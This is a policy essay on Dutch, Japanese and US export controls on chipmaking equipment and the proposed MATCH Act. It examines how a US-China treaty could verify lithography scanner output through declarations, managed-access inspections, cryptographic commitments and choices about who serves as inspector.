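The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV scanners out of China since 2019 and has required licences to export the most capable DUV scanners since September 2023. It widened the licence requirement a year later (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). ASML said the change covered two more of its immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i (NBC Miami). From April 2025, the controls also cover some measuring and inspection equipment (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025). The rules define the equipment by its technology or performance (in English as CSIS, *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*).

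The United States relies more on lists of companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and the memory maker YMTC in 2022. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Officials decide case by case whether the restrictions also cover a subsidiary or affiliate.

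American and allied rules differ mainly on servicing. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but the Dutch and Japanese governments still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap.

The MATCH Act would require allies to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. If they refused, the United States would claim jurisdiction over their companies' machines. The Senate version of April 2026 gives them 150 days and the House version 240, with possible extensions. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Neither bill was law at that point. Her unnamed sources also said that, after a late change,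 ASML would need American permission to service restricted scanners in China instead of being banned from doing so.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the US bill's restrictions go "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). IO+ reports that under decrees China adopted this year, foreign companies could face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A Japanese company that sold parts to Aishengna could therefore be punished in China if it stopped and in the United States if it continued.

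### How a declaration could feed the controls

Both April versions of the bill target Chinese toolmakers as well as chipmakers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), any facility owned by a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment is a "key" facility. American agencies would have to list these facilities every year and ensure that exports to them need a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Aishengna would qualify because of what it makes. A production declaration would give the agencies proof of what it makes, along with the address of an assembly building that reporters never identified.

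The restrictions would cover foreign goods with any controlled American content, and even goods containing chips made with American technology. Few precision instruments would fall outside that definition. If the serial numbers in Aishengna's declaration identified its Japanese parts, Washington could ask Tokyo to block exactly the ones the company could not replace. China might then lose most of a year's production, or about 20 scanners under the plan for 2027.

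The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) also covers any organisation with a joint venture or research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. An optics institute that helped develop a lens could lose access to foreign equipment for all its other work. Chinese companies might then hesitate to work with a declared plant.

Output declarations would also show American officials which tools China still struggles to make. This matters because both versions of the bill restrict equipment that China cannot make in quantity and to the standard of the world's leading supplier. The Senate version defines sufficient quantity as 75 percent of current demand from China and the other countries it covers. Chinese buyers acquired about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, so at that rate the threshold would be about 68 a year, more than three times Aishengna's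 plan for 2027. Immersion scanners would stay restricted even if China met the threshold, because the Senate version names them separately, so the declarations would be more useful for other tools.

The United States could learn some of this without a treaty. Japan knows what its own companies export, and intelligence agencies presumably know more about Aishengna than newspapers have reported. The declaration would reveal the most about the Chinese suppliers, which do not appear in foreign customs records.

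### Why China would see it as unequal

ASML already tells investors how many machines of each type it sells, so declaring its output would be much less intrusive for it than for Aishengna. China started building its own tools to escape foreign controls, which stop it from buying better ones. Under the treaty, it would have to report its progress to the governments that impose those controls.

A treaty between only China and the United States would worsen the imbalance. American inspectors could watch the plants in Shanghai that finish scanners. Chinese inspectors could visit American fabs, ASML's module factory in Connecticut and perhaps Substrate, but no established company finishes scanners in the United States. China could inspect ASML's plant in Veldhoven and the Nikon and Canon plants in Japan only if the Netherlands and Japan also joined.

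China would still get a way to check American fabs in return. These fabs import nearly all their scanners, so Chinese inspectors could compare ASML's deliveries with the machines they found there.

### What the other toolmakers would fear

ASML has the most to lose from an inspector who understands its designs, because they are the most valuable. Former ASML engineers reportedly helped to build the Shenzhen prototype, and the company would be reluctant to let Chinese officials into its cleanrooms. Nikon and Canon would worry about their designs reaching ASML as well as China. Inspections would be especially awkward for Substrate, because an inspector checking the tools in its fabs might also see how the company makes its chips.

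Reports from listed companies could also be used for insider trading. If ASML reported every shipment 14 days ahead, anyone with access to the reports could estimate its quarterly sales before investors saw them. The planned output would also show which chipmakers were about to expand, and Intel, for example, would not want TSMC to know how many High NA scanners it had ordered.

But designs can leak in other ways. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites a pseudonymous lithography veteran who thinks ASML's machines in China would probably pass to Aishengna if ASML had to stop servicing them. Aishengna could then hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. An inspector who reads the serial number on a closed housing would learn almost nothing by comparison.

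### Limiting what inspectors see

Managed access is the usual way to protect secrets during an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections, the host state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log computers off and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms of their choice. If it keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it has no banned purpose. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol allows similar limits to protect commercial secrets, provided the IAEA can still do what it needs to rule out undeclared nuclear material.

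States have tested the convention's rules on covering equipment mainly in exercises, and there is more practical experience with nuclear plants. Brazil, for example, hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, and in 2004 the IAEA agreed to an arrangement that left them largely out of sight. Inspectors could still track the uranium going in and out. A scanner plant has no comparable material to track, so inspectors have to see the machines.

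Inspectors can count scanners without seeing inside them, so the panels can stay on and workers can cover any open wafer stage. A covered object big enough to be another scanner is more difficult. Inspectors could measure it first and ask for the cover to be removed only if a set of projection optics would fit underneath. START's exit checks followed the same principle.

Limiting the number of rooms inspectors may enter would work badly. If a plant has 40 rooms and one contains an unreported scanner, inspectors who may enter ten have a one in four chance of finding it. They could instead rule out every room with a door too narrow for a scanner module and look inside all the others.

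A general exemption for national security would be worse. The United States' version of the Additional Protocol exempts activities of direct national security significance. China could ask for the same wording and then use it to exempt Aishengna, because a country under export controls can plausibly describe its only maker of immersion scanners as vital to its security.

Portal monitoring without entry protects the production process better than managed access does. It does not protect output figures or customers' names, which the inspectors are there to check. Recording modules as they arrive could also reveal the suppliers. The plant could reduce that risk by having workers repack the modules in plain crates before they reach the gate, so that inspectors would learn each module's type and treaty serial number but not its maker.

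### Choosing the inspectors

The harm this information does depends heavily on who receives it. In arms control, the inspectors are usually officials of another party or employees of an international body. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares the two using an Alva Myrdal Centre database at Uppsala University of 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international body 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate.

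The analysis was done at a two-day research event in April 2026 and published as a blog post, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. But the difference is large and easy to explain, since two governments can arrange to inspect each other, while dozens would need hundreds of separate arrangements to do the same.

If a treaty between China and the United States followed this pattern, American officials would inspect the plant in Shanghai. Their government also maintains the Entity List, so China would have to assume that anything they recorded could be used to impose sanctions. The pattern is a poor guide to whether China would accept such inspections, because many of the bilateral treaties were between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union did not depend on America's allies for missile parts, so it had less to fear from revealing a supplier's name.

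A neutral inspectorate could receive the whole declaration and tell the two governments only whether the machines matched it. This would protect China much better, but the inspectorate would be hard to staff, because many of the people who know scanners best are Dutch or Japanese and China might not consider them neutral. The American government might also distrust a bare "yes" from an organisation that Chinese hackers could break into, and China would have the same worry about American hackers.

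Toolmakers would worry that inspectors might later work for a competitor. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this already drives expertise away. After seven years of visiting ASML, Nikon and Aishengna, an inspector would be a very attractive recruit for any of them. The treaty could ban inspectors from joining a toolmaker for a few years after they leave. It would be simpler to hire inspectors who can check seals and serial numbers, and to call in lithography engineers only when there is a dispute.

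Argentina and Brazil compromised in 1991 by setting up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries. The joint agency owns the data, though each government has its own people in the agency. It helps that neither country is trying to hold back the other's nuclear industry.

If the Netherlands and Japan joined the treaty to give China access to their plants, it would no longer be bilateral, and an institutional inspectorate would be a more natural choice. Such an inspectorate would also suit the cameras proposed for the test stands, since institutional inspectors in the Uppsala data use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors do.

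### Limiting what they pass on

The inspectorate could publish its figures late or only as totals. Delaying publication would do no harm, because the inspectors would still receive each report within days. It would solve ASML's problem with early sales figures, but it would not help China if the inspectors were American officials. Delaying the reports to the inspectors would weaken monitoring, since a plant making 20 scanners a year could ship ten during a six-month delay before anyone looked for them.

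A national total hides a company's output only if several other companies contribute to it. If Aishengna is China's only maker of immersion scanners, the national total is Aishengna's output. Japan has two established makers of dry scanners, Nikon and Canon, so each could subtract its own output from the total to find the other's.

The host state could also seal its declaration until a dispute arises, using a cryptographic commitment instead of an envelope. The state adds a long random number to the declaration and puts both through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. It gives the string to the other parties and keeps the file. They can't work out the declaration from the string, but if the state later changes even one digit, the string will no longer match. Without the random number, another government could guess the declaration by hashing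 every possible total from zero to 100 and seeing which result matched.

The state could seal each machine's record separately. If inspectors found machine 19 in a fab and questioned where its lens had come from, the state could open that record and leave the others sealed. This would suit suppliers' names and the makers' own serial numbers, which inspectors need only when something looks wrong. Sealed records would also help after a gap in monitoring, because the host state could not have rewritten them during the gap.

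Destinations can't stay sealed in the same way, because inspectors have to check nearly every scanner and so would open nearly every record. A commitment also proves only that a state has not changed its declaration, which may have been false from the start, and the state could refuse to open the commitment. The treaty could require an encrypted copy of the declaration in a neutral country, with the key split between several holders, but China would then have to trust them not to combine the pieces without good cause.

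The treaty could also forbid governments from using its data for sanctions. Similarly, Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets parties use confidential data from the OPCW only in connection with their rights and duties under the convention. A breach of the lithography rule would be hard to prove. Suppose the United States sanctioned a lens maker a month after the company appeared in a declaration. American officials could say, perhaps truthfully, that they had found the company's name in a job notice.

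The MATCH Act could make such a promise harder to keep. Under the U.S. House version, agencies that review an item or company and leave it off the list must certify to Congress that the government has no information suggesting it belongs there. An official who had read China's declaration might be unable to sign that statement honestly. Congress would have to write an exception for treaty data into the law.

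A ban on sanctions would be easier to enforce than a ban on using the data. The United States could promise to impose no new restrictions on any declared plant or supplier while inspections continued, regardless of how it had learned of them. This would give China a reason to declare its suppliers, because declaration would protect them. The promise would need exceptions for unrelated offences, such as selling weapons parts to a country under an arms embargo, and the two governments would probably argue about those exceptions.

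### Relief from export controls in exchange

China might accept more intrusive monitoring if it could buy more tools. Iran accepted monitoring of its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief, and the United States has already bargained over chip controls with China. In 2025, President Trump agreed to suspend for a year a rule extending controls to the affiliates of listed Chinese companies, according to Amuse on X's opinion piece *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*.

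A one-year suspension would be too little to offer China for a full declaration. The United States can restore a control at any time, as it did with its sanctions on Iran, but China can't make the names of its suppliers secret again. The two sides could reduce this risk by exchanging concessions in stages. China might begin by declaring the number of finished scanners and their serial numbers, then add their destinations after receiving the first licences.

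The MATCH Act would limit what American negotiators could offer because, as ChinaTalk points out, no president could lift the controls alone once they were in law. The House version would leave some room to negotiate because it would expire after five years. The late change to the servicing rules, if it survives, would also leave room, because officials could allow ASML to maintain scanners in fabs that admitted inspectors. This would keep existing machines running without adding new ones, and ASML's engineers would continue to see where the machines were.

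New scanners for ordinary chips would be worth more to China. It makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. The Hindustan Times article explains that China could not expand this production without new DUV machines. But an immersion scanner bought for car chips can also make AI chips. If inspectors could confirm what a fab was making, the United States would have less reason to refuse the sale. However, many supporters of the controls want to slow Chinese chipmaking in general, and inspections would not change their minds.

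### What the missile plants prove

Supporters of monitoring can fairly point out that governments have accepted this much intrusion before. The Soviet government let American inspectors look inside some of the canisters at Votkinsk while the plant was assembling long-range nuclear missiles, and few things in a scanner plant could be as sensitive. Letting foreign inspectors read the serial numbers on boxes of lenses is a small concession by comparison.

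Critics can answer that the two governments had agreed to destroy a whole class of missile before they let inspectors watch the gates, so the inspectors were confirming a limit that both sides wanted. China has not agreed to limit its scanners and plans to build as many as it can. Counting missiles also gave the Americans no way to slow production at Votkinsk, whereas a list of Aishengna's suppliers could help them stop its production altogether.

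The missile precedent is therefore much stronger for a treaty that already limits AI chips. Under such a treaty, China would declare its scanners to show that it was keeping a promise, and it would receive the same assurance about American fabs. If the United States asked for the declaration as a sign of good faith before any limits existed, China would have to give its main rival a list of targets for very little in return. It would probably refuse, and the refusal would not be good evidence that it had a secret plant.
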